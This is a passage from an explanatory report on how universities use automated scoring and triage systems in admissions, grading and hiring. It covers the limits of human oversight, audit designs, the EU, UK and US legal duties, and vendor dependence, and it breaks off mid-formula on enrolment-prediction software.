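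The coordinator at Purdue lacked separate information, because they mostly checked passages that GPT-5.2 had chosen. A lecturer who checks a detector's flag by rereading the essay lacks competence, because people are worse than the leading detectors at recognising AI text. In *what Paul Meehl might say about graduate school admissions*, Yarkoni doubts that professors are experts at selecting students, since they do it only once a year. Training can help a little. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) recommends showing staff cases in which the system failed, because research has found that this can reduce automation bias.

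At Austin, a four-minute check gave reviewers little time to consider a publication that GRADE could not take into account.

In 2016, Italian committees lost the authority to pass candidates who fell below the publication thresholds. Reviewers who have authority may still not use it if doing so takes too much work. Austin's reviewers could accept GRADE's score with almost no work, but had to read the whole file to change it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that overriding a recommendation should not harm the careers of staff whose employer measures how many cases they get through. Staff may also hesitate to act against their employer's wishes. The Supervisor describes an experiment in which 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals followed discriminatory recommendations as readily as fair ones and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

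Feedback is the hardest condition to meet in admissions, because a professor who rejects an applicant the system recommended almost never finds out how that applicant would have done.

### Green's argument

Ben Green of the University of Michigan doubts that people can do the checking that policies assign to them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents and identifies three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, but an agency can get around this by having someone approve every output without reading it. Others leave the final decision to human discretion, but people often dismiss a system's good advice and accept its bad advice. The strictest ask for "meaningful" oversight, in which the overseer can override the system, understands it and considers all the relevant information. None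 of these policies defines the term. Explanations of a system's output are supposed to help, but they can make people trust the system more even when it is wrong.

Part of the difficulty is inherent in oversight. Institutions adopt a system because it outperforms their staff at a task, then ask the same staff to spot its errors.

Green also argues that ineffective oversight does harm by making a faulty system look safe to adopt. One of his examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a score predicting reoffending as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green finds this circular, because there is no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence. He argues that if the score was allowed to change sentences, the court should have asked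 whether it was accurate and fair enough.

Green was writing about governments, but the same question applies to UNC's writing score. If the score never changes a decision, the university is wasting its money. If it does, the fact that readers can override it does not show that the changes are improvements.

Green would instead require an agency, before adopting a system, to justify it in writing with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then to get public approval. Where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy, he would let the algorithm do most of the deciding, since too much human involvement could make the results worse.

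### Who takes the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who operate automated systems can take the blame for a failure and so protect the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Green gives the example of Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the investigators, although the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

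Purdue's coordinator would be an obvious person to blame for a missed applicant, even though nobody can reliably catch such mistakes at 12 seconds per file. But in the disputes that became public, the institution usually took the formal blame, as at Adelphi, Houston and St George's, although St George's staff were criticised too. These cases may understate how often individual staff are blamed, because people sue institutions and a university can discipline a lecturer privately.

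There is also good reason for a named person to sign each decision. As *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out, software can make a decision seem to come from nobody, and people can dispute it more effectively with someone identifiable. That person is less likely to become a scapegoat if they can also suspend the system, and if the university examines the workload and the software before the individual when an error occurs.

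### When people do catch errors

The best evidence against Green's pessimism comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020) studied what happened when a technical fault made the program display some wrong scores. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but only about 30% of the rest.

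A very high score flagged a report, and staff then needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate it. Staff investigated 66% of all flagged reports and 57% of those flagged by mistake. They therefore corrected only partly for the mistaken flags, although some of the wrongly flagged families may have needed a visit anyway.

These staff had separate information because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records. The correct score was also only a prediction, but the results of the investigations suggest that their judgement was sound. Among the reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15 that staff investigated, social workers opened a case for more than half of those that the program had scored too low, compared with 15% of the others.

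Other evidence supports Green. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged whether statements were true with help from a lie-detection model. Those with the better model would have been right about 89% of the time if they had always followed it, but they overrode it often enough to do worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. The combination tended to help in tasks where people outperformed the AI.

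Average results can hide the skill of some overseers. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, cites a study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm advising them. However, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most studies use artificial tasks or are purely theoretical, so they provide little evidence of how oversight works in a department during admissions season.

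### Formulas against expert judgement

Evidence from selection and admissions gives another reason to be wary of overrides. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples from 17 studies. In each study, a formula and human experts had predicted how the same kind of candidates would do, using similar information such as test scores and interview ratings. The table shows how strongly each method's predictions correlated with the outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Formulas tend to fit the data they were built on too well, so the stricter estimate shows how they would probably do with new candidates.

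| Outcome | Samples | Formula | Formula, stricter estimate | Expert judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Job advancement | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade average | 6 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The formula did better than the experts on job performance, training and grades. On the stricter estimate, it did only as well as the experts on advancement and on the other academic outcomes (faculty evaluations, exam performance and degree completion).

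Those last outcomes probably matter most to a doctoral programme, but the evidence on them is limited. The figure for expert judgement is based on 161 students, and individual studies conflict. In a 1971 study of graduate admissions, the committee's ratings correlated with later achievement at 0.19, compared with 0.40 for a formula, but only 23 students had committee ratings. In a 1964 study of 38 graduate students, the correlations were 0.74 for faculty ratings and 0.54 for the formula.

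Kuncel and colleagues think experts do worse mainly because they are inconsistent, giving an interview more weight for one candidate than for the next without good reason. Earlier research found that a formula built from an expert's own past judgements usually predicts outcomes better than the expert does, because it applies the same weights every time. So some of GRADE's disagreements with the Austin committee may have been the committee's mistakes.

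If staff can override a good formula whenever they like, they will probably make its predictions worse on average. Extra information may not prevent this, since many of the experts had more of it than the formula and still did worse. Kuncel and colleagues suggest letting experts make only limited adjustments to the formula's score, recording their reasons, and averaging several people's ratings. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) likewise conclude that formulas match or beat holistic judgement in educational selection, and note that practitioners rarely use them.

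This argument applies to formulas tested against outcomes, whereas GRADE, PEG and Virginia Tech's essay reader were only trained to reproduce human judgements. The studies also compared formulas with experts working separately. They did not test an expert who sees the formula's result and departs from it only when a file contains something unusual, such as an illness that explains a bad year. An accurate formula can also be unfair, or predict something the university should not select for.

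Kuncel and colleagues would have experts start from the formula's score, whereas critics of automation bias want people to judge first. Starting from the score makes sense if the formula has a good record of predicting the relevant outcome. If it is untested or cannot take important parts of the file into account, the reader's independent judgement is worth more.

### 1,000 errors in 10,000 files

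Suppose a system sorts 10,000 files into "accept" and "reject" and gets 1,000 of them wrong. Suppose also that a human reader catches 70% of the errors when judging each file before seeing the system's answer, but 30% when seeing the answer first. The reader would miss 300 errors in the first case and 700 in the second. These rates are invented, but the direction of the difference fits the evidence on anchoring.

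Readers can also change correct answers to wrong ones. If m is the number of system errors among N files, c the share of them that the reader catches, and f the share of correct answers that the reader wrongly changes, then

errors remaining = m(1 − c) + f(N − m)

Suppose the reader who judges first wrongly changes 5% of the 9,000 correct answers, and the reader who sees the system's answer first wrongly changes 1%. That adds 450 errors for the first reader and 90 for the second, bringing their totals to 750 and 790. The large advantage of judging first almost disappears, and judging first would lead to more errors if that reader wrongly changed more than about 5.4% of the correct answers.

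Oversight also gets harder to justify as the system improves. With 1,000 errors, a reader who catches 70% of them does more good than harm if they wrongly change fewer than 7.8% of the correct answers. With 100 errors, the limit falls to 0.7%.

A university might try to fix this by sending every disagreement to a second person, as Virginia Tech does when its two essay scores are far enough apart. In the example, the first reader disagrees with the system on 1,150 files. The system was wrong on 700 of these and the reader on the other 450. If the second person is always right, all 1,150 are decided correctly. But the second person never sees the 300 files on which the first reader and the system gave the same wrong answer.

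When the reader sees the system's answer first, only 390 files go to the second person and 700 errors go undetected. Agreement between the reader and the system rises from 88.5% to 96.1%, which might look like an improvement in a report to the dean.

Human reviewers can make the same errors as a machine even when its output hasn't anchored them. At St George's, the program and the human selectors marked down the same applicants, so a rule that flagged disagreements between them would have caught very little of the discrimination. Writing style may be a similar problem today. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that style severely affected two LLMs' marks for essays but had little effect on their marks for mathematics. If human readers favour the same style, checking for disagreements won't reveal the bias.

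### What different designs can detect

| Design | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden scores | Errors where an unaided reader disagrees with the system | Errors the reader shares |
| Random audits | The overall error rate, including files where reader and system agreed | Most rare faults |
| Seeded test cases | Whether readers notice known kinds of error | Kinds of error nobody thought to plant |
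| Override logs | Who overrides, when, and for which groups | Whether the overrides were right |
| Appeals to a fresh reader | Errors that the affected person can see | Errors in the person's favour, and people who do not appeal |
| Full reading of a sample of rejected files | Good candidates whom the system and the first reader both passed over | Candidates wrongly accepted |

Hiding the score until the reader has recorded a judgement protects against anchoring, but the reader has to read the whole file, which takes up much of the time the system was meant to save. If readers can revise their judgements after seeing the score, the university should keep both versions so that it can see how much the score changed them and in which direction.

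An audit can find shared errors if the auditors do not make the same ones. Auditors should therefore read the files without seeing either earlier judgement, and ideally include people from outside the department. In the example, auditing 400 random files would estimate the system's 10% error rate to within about three percentage points. But if a fault affected only 20 of the 10,000 files, the audit would miss all 20 about 44% of the time. The Supervisor recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and warns that an audit may find an error only after it has done harm.

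To keep security staff alert, airports use software called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images and immediately shows screeners whether they spotted them. An admissions office could likewise add a file to each reader's queue for an invented applicant with an excellent record and a wrongly low score. This would give readers some of the feedback that admissions normally lacks, although they may get better only at spotting the planted files.

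A department can also test the software on scripts whose correct marks are already known. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (Zhou, Wang and Li, 2026) found that an LLM's marking standards drifted from those of human experts as its conversation history grew. Giving the model the same few scripts at intervals would reveal this drift before many students received a wrong mark.

Override logs are easy to keep, but a high rate of agreement is hard to interpret. The Supervisor cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. This could mean that the system was good or that officers were accepting its recommendations without scrutiny. Logs are more useful for comparing how decision-makers treat different groups. Green cites evidence that American judges often treated Black defendants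 more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, and a university could look for a similar pattern in its own overrides.

Appeals bring in facts that neither the system nor the reader had. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025), a study of a bioinformatics course, recommends letting students request a manual review. The reviewer should be someone new, unlike at Adelphi, and should not have seen the original mark. But students rarely appeal a mark that is too high, and rejected applicants usually do not know enough about the decision to challenge it. A system's stricter mark may also be right. In *Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models* (2025), LLMs marked more harshly than people, mostly because they found real errors that the human markers had missed, though the course had only ten students.

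Reading a sample of rejected files in full would help most with triage systems such as GRADE. Readers should get these files mixed with others and without scores, so that they do not know which ones the system rejected. In 2013, GRADE sorted 413 applicants into likely rejections. Reading 100 of their files at 20 minutes each would have taken about 33 hours. Even if the readers had found no mistakes, the true error rate could have been as high as about 3%, or roughly a dozen of the 413 applicants.

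## What does the law require of universities that use these systems?

Most of the law on automated decision systems concerns what an institution must tell people, whether a person took part in the decision, and whether the outcome was discriminatory. Few laws would require a university to reread a sample of its rejected files, though it is free to do so. Some rules cover any system that influences a decision, while others apply only if no person was meaningfully involved, so how strictly the same score is regulated can vary greatly from place to place.

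### The EU AI Act's list

Most of the duties in the EU AI Act, a regulation passed in 2024, concern "high-risk" systems. *Annex III*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the uses that normally count as high-risk. In education, these are deciding admission, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests. In employment, they include recruitment, promotion, dismissal and performance evaluation.

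A listed system is not high-risk if it does not materially influence the outcome, for instance because it only prepares material for someone else's assessment. The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives the exemptions and one exception to them: a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their performance. GRADE predicted the committee's decisions, not applicants' later performance, but it scored applicants by processing their grades, test scores and letters, so it would very probably count as profiling.

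The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page applies these rules to examples.

| Use | Commission's view |
|---|---|
| Evaluating applications to determine eligibility for admission | High-risk |
| Determining eligibility for a scholarship from financial data | High-risk |
| Translating, indexing and organising application files | Exempt |
| Checking a committee's past admissions decisions for unusual patterns | Exempt |
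| Proposing grades for work that counts towards a final result | High-risk |
| Calculating a weighted average of existing grades | Exempt |
| Monitoring students for cheating during an exam | High-risk |
| Checking homework for plagiarism against a database | Not on the list |

The Commission leaves out plagiarism software (last row) because nobody monitors students live while they do the work. The same reasoning seems to exclude AI-text detectors that check essays written at home, although a false accusation can harm a student more than a wrong mark.

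Another example is hard to reconcile with the rule on profiling. The Commission exempts software that analyses a student's keystrokes and mouse movements to confirm a human invigilator's suspicion of cheating, because the invigilator became suspicious first. But the software still evaluates the student's behaviour, and a report that strongly indicates cheating could easily turn a weak suspicion into a formal accusation.

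The European Commission counts recruitment tools as high-risk if they compare CVs with a job description and label candidates a "high fit" or "low fit", even if recruiters can override them. A European university that used Workday's skill matching to hire lecturers would therefore probably be using a high-risk system. The Commission's examples are only guidance. It was supposed to publish final guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, but Kowalski (2026), a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft, still described them as a draft in August.

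The Act also covers only AI, and its preamble excludes software that just carries out rules written entirely by people. Italy's publication thresholds therefore fall outside it. The St George's program might have too, since Franglen adjusted its scoring by hand, but discrimination law would still have applied.

### Duties of providers and deployers

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system or puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it. A university that buys an essay scorer is a deployer, while one that builds its own, as the Austin department did, is both provider and deployer. A university can also become a provider unintentionally if it uses a general-purpose chatbot for a high-risk purpose, such as marking exams.

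Providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, train it on data of suitable quality and document how it works, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*. Providers of systems for education and employment assess their own compliance, without an outside inspector. They must also design the system so that people can oversee it. Article 14, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard the system's output or stop it.

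The deployer's duties are in the European Commission's *Article 26* page. A university would have to:

- follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system performs
- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- keep the system's logs for at least six months
- tell applicants, students and candidates that it is using the system on them
- tell staff and their representatives before using it to evaluate staff
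- suspend the system and report it if it appears to present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

Public universities must also assess the system's likely effect on people's rights before using it. Private universities may have to as well, because the European Commission's *Recital 96* page lists education among the public services that private bodies can provide.

The list of what overseers need does not include time, unless "support" covers it. The two articles on oversight also do not require evidence that overseers catch mistakes. Green thought an agency should have to show such evidence before adopting a system.

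### When the duties begin

Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. The technical standards and the national bodies meant to check compliance were both late.

Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A public university may count as a public authority, depending on national law. A private one could keep using an old essay scorer indefinitely as long as its design didn't change significantly. That condition may be hard to meet with a scorer built on an LLM, because vendors often replace their models, and a new model could well count as a significant change.

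The EU AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025. One forbids systems that infer people's emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data in education or at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Caltech's staff look for joy in applicants' recorded interviews. Staff at an EU university could do the same, but the university could not use software to infer joy from applicants' faces or voices.

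It is less clear whether universities must already explain their decisions. Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. It covers decisions based on a high-risk system's output even when a person makes them. The postponement does not mention Article 86, which the European Commission's *Article 86* page places in a different chapter. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems do not apply until December 2027. A rejected applicant could ask for an explanation now, but the university would have a decent argument for refusing.

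### Peer review and grants

Annex III does not mention peer review or research grants. Rejecting a paper is not a decision about education or employment, and a project grant is not one of the essential public benefits on the list. So AAAI's AI reviews and the "la Caixa" Foundation's triage of proposals would probably fall outside the high-risk rules. A fellowship that pays the applicant's salary is a harder case, because choosing a fellow looks a lot like recruitment.

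The same software can therefore be high-risk in one use but not in another. The high-risk duties apply when a university uses a model's rating of a paper to decide whether to promote the paper's author, but not when a journal uses the model to rate the paper.

Systems built solely for scientific research are exempt from the AI Act, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The exemption covers an experiment on whether LLMs can mark essays, but not a system that a university then uses to mark them.

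### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An institution can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the institution relies on a contract or consent, the person can have a human intervene, give their view and contest the result. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities treat university admission as significant enough to qualify, and say that a token human approval does not exempt a decision from the rule.

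The word "solely" seems to exclude almost everything in this field, since a person nearly always signs off on the decision. The EU Court of Justice narrowed that exclusion in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision.

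The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The Court reasoned that if calculating the score did not count as a decision, people would have no effective protection, because the agency could say that it only calculated scores and the bank would be unable to explain them.

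An essay score like Virginia Tech's would probably not meet this test, because a person also scores every essay and the essays are only part of the application. UNC's writing score comes somewhat closer, because readers were told to consider it, along with other factors, when moving hundreds of borderline applicants. The answer would change if a university rejected everyone below a certain essay score.

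GRADE's triage score comes much closer. The committee used it to rank most of the applicants who got only a quick check. If a European department did this today, it would have trouble showing that it had not drawn strongly on the score. (SCHUFA was a separate company, whereas GRADE belonged to the department, but the Court's concern about evading the rule seems to apply to both.)

Outcomes alone cannot establish whether a university drew strongly on a score. Suppose two universities each give 400 applicants a low triage score and admit only two of them. At one, staff glance at each file with the score in front of them, while at the other, staff read each file fully without seeing the score. Only the first university has drawn strongly on the score, even though the figures are identical. Records of what staff saw and how long they spent on each file are therefore important evidence.

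People subject to an automated decision can also ask for meaningful information about its logic. In February 2025, in a case involving the credit company Dun & Bradstreet, the Court said that they must receive an understandable account of how the system used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. A printout of GRADE's weights would not have met this standard. AlgoSoc argues that the AI Act's right to an explanation may have limited practical effect because this older right already exists. The AI Act's right could still matter to people affected by decisions that fall outside Article 22 because humans were sufficiently involved.

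### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote its version of Article 22. Since February 2026, an organisation has generally been able to make significant decisions by software alone, as long as it tells the person and lets them put their side, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. They could apply to an admissions system that processes essays, since applicants often write about an illness or their background.

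The Act counts a decision as automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement", and the organisation must consider how far profiling produced the result. That wording should cover someone who approves a list without looking at it, but it is less clear whether it covers a reader who spends four minutes on a file. British courts may take SCHUFA into account but do not have to follow it.

The A-level grades of 2020 show how much can depend on the stage at which people are involved. According to the UK's data protection regulator, Ofqual's position at the time was that its algorithm did not make automated decisions because teachers and exam board staff were involved. Teachers did supply the rankings, but for students like Leila Marsh, nobody looked at the individual result before the algorithm's grade became official. The new wording refers to involvement "in the taking of the decision",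 which gives such a student a better argument that the decision was automated.

Students in England and Wales can take a complaint to the OIA, the student ombudsman, which cannot overrule academic judgement. If software produced the mark and nobody checked it, a student could argue that no academic judgement was made and that this limit does not apply. Rejected applicants cannot complain to the OIA because it does not handle admissions.

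### The United States

The US has no general federal law on automated decisions, so a person's rights depend on the type of institution, the state and the kind of harm.

Federal law forbids universities that take federal money from discriminating by race, national origin or disability. A similar ban on sex discrimination does not cover undergraduate admissions at private colleges. A program that deducted points for foreign names, as the one at St George's effectively did, would be plainly illegal. A model that marks some groups lower because of their writing style is much harder to challenge. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that individuals can sue under the main law on race in education only for intentional discrimination. Federal agencies could still act on unequal effects, but in April 2025 President Trump told them to make such cases a low priority.

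Job candidates have more protection, because employment law lets individuals sue over unequal effects, which is the basis of the age claim against Workday. But if a university finds that its system disadvantages a racial group, adding points to that group's scores would probably be illegal after the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against Harvard's admissions policy. The university would have to change the model or stop using it.

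Public universities must also respect due process. A student facing suspension or expulsion for cheating is entitled to know the accusation and answer it. Courts interfere much less with marks. In *Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing* (1985), the Supreme Court said judges should not override an academic decision unless the people responsible "did not actually exercise professional judgment". This deference depends on someone having exercised judgement, so a lecturer who passes on an LLM's marks without reading them might lose its protection, though this argument seems to be untested. The Houston teachers' case shows that a secret score can violate due process, but it concerned people with rights in jobs they already held, and a rejected applicant usually has no comparable right.

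At private universities, students mostly rely on the institution's own rules, as Orion Newby did at Adelphi.

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) lets students inspect their records and ask for inaccurate ones to be corrected. Some UNC students discovered through such a request that software had scored their essays. FERPA does not let students dispute whether a mark was deserved, and it does not cover applicants who never enrolled.

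### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 that cover automated decisions about education and employment. From January 2027, businesses must tell people when they use such systems and, in many cases, explain the result or let people opt out. But the underlying law covers only for-profit businesses, which excludes UCLA, Caltech and nearly every other well-known university in the state. The state's separate employment rules, in force since October 2025, have a wider reach. They apply discrimination law to automated hiring tools and require employers to keep related records for four years.

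Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The new law covers education and employment, but it drops the annual impact assessments and the duty to guard against discrimination, as Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) explains. The remaining requirements are mainly notice, disclosure, record-keeping and human review, according to Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite*.

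The new law applies to systems that "materially influence" a decision (Greenberg Traurig, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*). That threshold is lower than the EU's "draws strongly" and would probably cover UNC's writing score for a borderline applicant. However, only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*), so an applicant who gets no notice cannot sue over it.

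The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may come later. LawFuel reported in June that a court had suspended enforcement while xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenges the law. The suspension lasts until two weeks after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law, and xAI does not have to file that request until the state finishes its detailed rules. The Trump administration has also been trying to override state AI laws.

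### The House committee's letter

Congress is still collecting facts about how colleges use AI. On 7 September 2026 the House Committee on Education and Workforce asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, how colleges use it in admissions and in awarding their own scholarships, and how common this is. The committee also asked how colleges check that the output is accurate and treats applicants impartially. Universities have published very little about these checks.

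The letter does not require colleges to do anything. *House Ed Committee Investigates How AI Affects College Admissions* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes the committee's chairman, Tim Walberg, as hoping that the GAO's work will help "determine whether Congress should act".

### What each person can demand

Authors have the weakest legal position. In the EU and UK, an author whose paper was rejected by software could try to use data protection law, but it is uncertain whether losing one publication is a significant enough effect for that law to apply. The NeurIPS track for position papers would be an interesting test because it rejected some papers on their Pangram scores alone, which is about as strongly as a decision can draw on a score.

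In the table, "if automated" means that no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. In the EU, it also covers decisions that rely heavily on a score. The Colorado entries apply only if the state's law takes effect and is enforced.

| Person | Place | Notice | Reasons | Human review | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | EU | If automated; for all high-risk systems from December 2027 | If automated; otherwise under Article 86, probably from December 2027 | If automated | If automated |
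| Applicant | UK | If automated | If automated | If automated | If automated |
| Applicant | US | Colorado, from 2027 | Colorado, from 2027 | Colorado, from 2027 | University's own rules, or a discrimination claim |
| Student | EU | Same as EU applicant | Same as EU applicant | If automated | If automated; otherwise university's own rules |
| Student | UK | If automated | If automated | If automated | University's procedure, then the OIA in England and Wales |
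| Student | US | Before serious discipline at a public university | Can inspect records under FERPA | No general right | University's procedure; courts rarely change marks |
| Job candidate | EU | Same as EU applicant | Same as EU applicant | If automated | If automated, or a discrimination claim |
| Job candidate | UK | If automated | If automated | If automated | If automated, or a discrimination claim |
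| Job candidate | US | Colorado, from 2027 | Colorado, from 2027 | Colorado, from 2027 | Discrimination claim |
| Author | EU and UK | Journal's own rules; possibly data protection law, if automated | Same | Same | Same |
| Author | US | Journal's own rules | Journal's own rules | Journal's own rules | Journal's own rules |

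## What do vendors and revenue targets do to academic evaluation?

A university can explain a score only as well as it understands the system that produced it, and that often depends on what the vendor tells it. Houston's school district could not explain its teachers' scores because the vendor, SAS, kept the code secret even from the district. Many universities could end up in the same position. *Enrollment algorithms are contributing to the crises of higher education*, a 2021 paper from the American think tank Brookings, reports that the overwhelming majority of colleges that use software to plan enrolment buy it instead of developing it.

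Buying software can be perfectly sensible. The risk is vendor lock-in, which is dependence on a supplier that makes leaving costly or impractical.

### How a university becomes dependent

A few years after an admissions office buys a new system, the system holds its applications, readers' comments, scores and decisions in the vendor's format. If the office switched to a rival's system, it could probably export names and grades, but the new system might have nowhere to put a comment attached to one paragraph of an essay, or a record of who changed a score. Staff would also have to learn new procedures.

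Leaving a vendor is even harder when it supplies a scoring model. If UNC replaced PEG, its essay scorer, the new model would have to be trained on the university's own ratings, as PEG was, and a score of 3 out of 4 might not mean the same thing as it did under PEG.

These costs let a vendor charge more than its rivals. If moving to another system would cost a college $60,000 in staff time, and contracts last three years, the current vendor can charge up to $20,000 a year more than an equally good rival before the college would save money by switching.

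Vendors can also change a product while a university is using it. Vanderbilt complained that Turnitin had switched on its AI detector in April 2023 with less than 24 hours' notice and, at first, no way to turn it off. An update to a scoring model is harder to notice because the scores still come in the same format. If the vendor replaces the LLM behind an essay scorer, an essay that would have got 8 last year may get 7 this year. A university can detect such changes by rescoring a few hundred old essays after each update, but this is of little use unless its contract lets it keep the old version until the admissions cycle ends.

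A vendor can also withdraw a product. In September 2025, the College Board, the non-profit that runs the SAT, discontinued Landscape, a free tool that gave admissions officers data about an applicant's school and neighbourhood. It cited changing federal and state policy on using such information. Admissions officers had used Landscape to judge, for example, whether a test score was exceptional for the applicant's school. Colleges could rebuild some of the tool from public data, but the new admissions season had already begun.

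Shared systems are also attractive targets for theft. In 2019, intruders broke into applicants' records at Grinnell, Hamilton and Oberlin, three American colleges that used an admissions database called Slate, and offered to sell applicants their own files. The company behind Slate said the intruders had used weaknesses in the colleges' own password systems. If so, colleges need to improve their own security as much as they need to be careful about vendors.

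Universities can drop a product most easily when it does one job that they can do without. Washington State and Arcadia could drop their AI detectors without moving ten years of admissions records.

### "No humans, no hassle"

INSELECT, a company that sells a fully automated admissions platform, advertises it with the slogan "no humans, no hassle". Times Higher Education's *‘No humans, no hassle’ but does AI for overseas admissions work* (2025) reports that the company also offers on its website to help any university choose students the way Harvard and Oxford do. Both universities rely heavily on people to select students, and Oxford's tutors interview applicants. INSELECT's founder, Dmitri Nersesyan, said that "thoughtful AI deployment" could make AI a trusted partner in admissions and advising. This claim is more modest than the slogan, because a partner would presumably work alongside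 human staff.

Thomas Lancaster, who teaches computing at Imperial College London, replied that a person always needs to check that students can cope with the course and have the language skills for it. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, said universities cannot outsource their moral responsibility for fair admissions to a machine. She added that applicants may have to choose between accepting the collection of their data and not applying.

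Other companies make more careful claims. INTO, which recruits international students, says its system cuts processing from weeks to hours and does not yet use generative AI. ApplyBoard says it tests its AI tools against objective benchmarks and keeps people involved. A university can check a claim about speed by timing the work, but checking whether software chooses better students takes years because the university has to wait for them to graduate. Lauren Goodlad, a humanities professor at Rutgers, doubts that administrators know much about which products work.

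Some products also increase the need for others. iSchoolConnect recommends courses to students and lets them apply to several universities at once. Cato Rolea of Ecctis, which evaluates international qualifications, says such services can leave university staff with "massive bottlenecks" of applications, many of them nonsensical. Universities then have a reason to buy software that sorts applications.

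According to Higher Ed Dive, another vendor, Student Select, uses a university's admissions rubric and past decisions to sort applicants into three tiers by their likelihood of admission. Admissions officers can approve the top tier faster, while staff still review the others. This is safer for weak-looking applicants than GRADE's triage was, if staff read their files in full. Student Select also looks for critical thinking and personality traits in essays and recorded interviews.

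Brookings recommends extreme scepticism towards a similar claim by Kira Talent, arguing that algorithms cannot measure personality effectively. That argument is too sweeping for essays, where Lira and colleagues' models had modest success. But these researchers published their evidence, and one of them, Sidney D'Mello, told CU Boulder in 2023 that no college was using the models. A university should ask a vendor for evidence at least as good before it pays for personality scores.

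### Software that predicts who will enrol

Most American colleges depend on tuition, so they need to know how many of the students they admit will enrol. The share who enrol, called the yield, fell by nearly 15 percentage points at the average college between 2007 and 2017, to 33.7%, partly because students were applying to more colleges. Brookings estimates that at least 700 institutions were using enrolment management software by 2021. The largest vendors included Ruffalo Noel Levitz, with about 300 enrolment management clients, and EAB, with about 150.

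The software works in two steps. First, a model learns from past applicants which features are associated with enrolling. It commonly uses logistic regression, as GRADE did, but predicts the student's decision instead of the committee's. The data can include grades, test scores, family finances, distance from home, scholarship offers and the share of the college's emails that the applicant opened. Second, the college uses the model to compare ways of dividing its scholarship money. Staff and consultants usually test plans one at a time by hand, but an optimisation program can compare thousands.

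For each applicant, the expected income is

R(a) = p(a) × (T − a)

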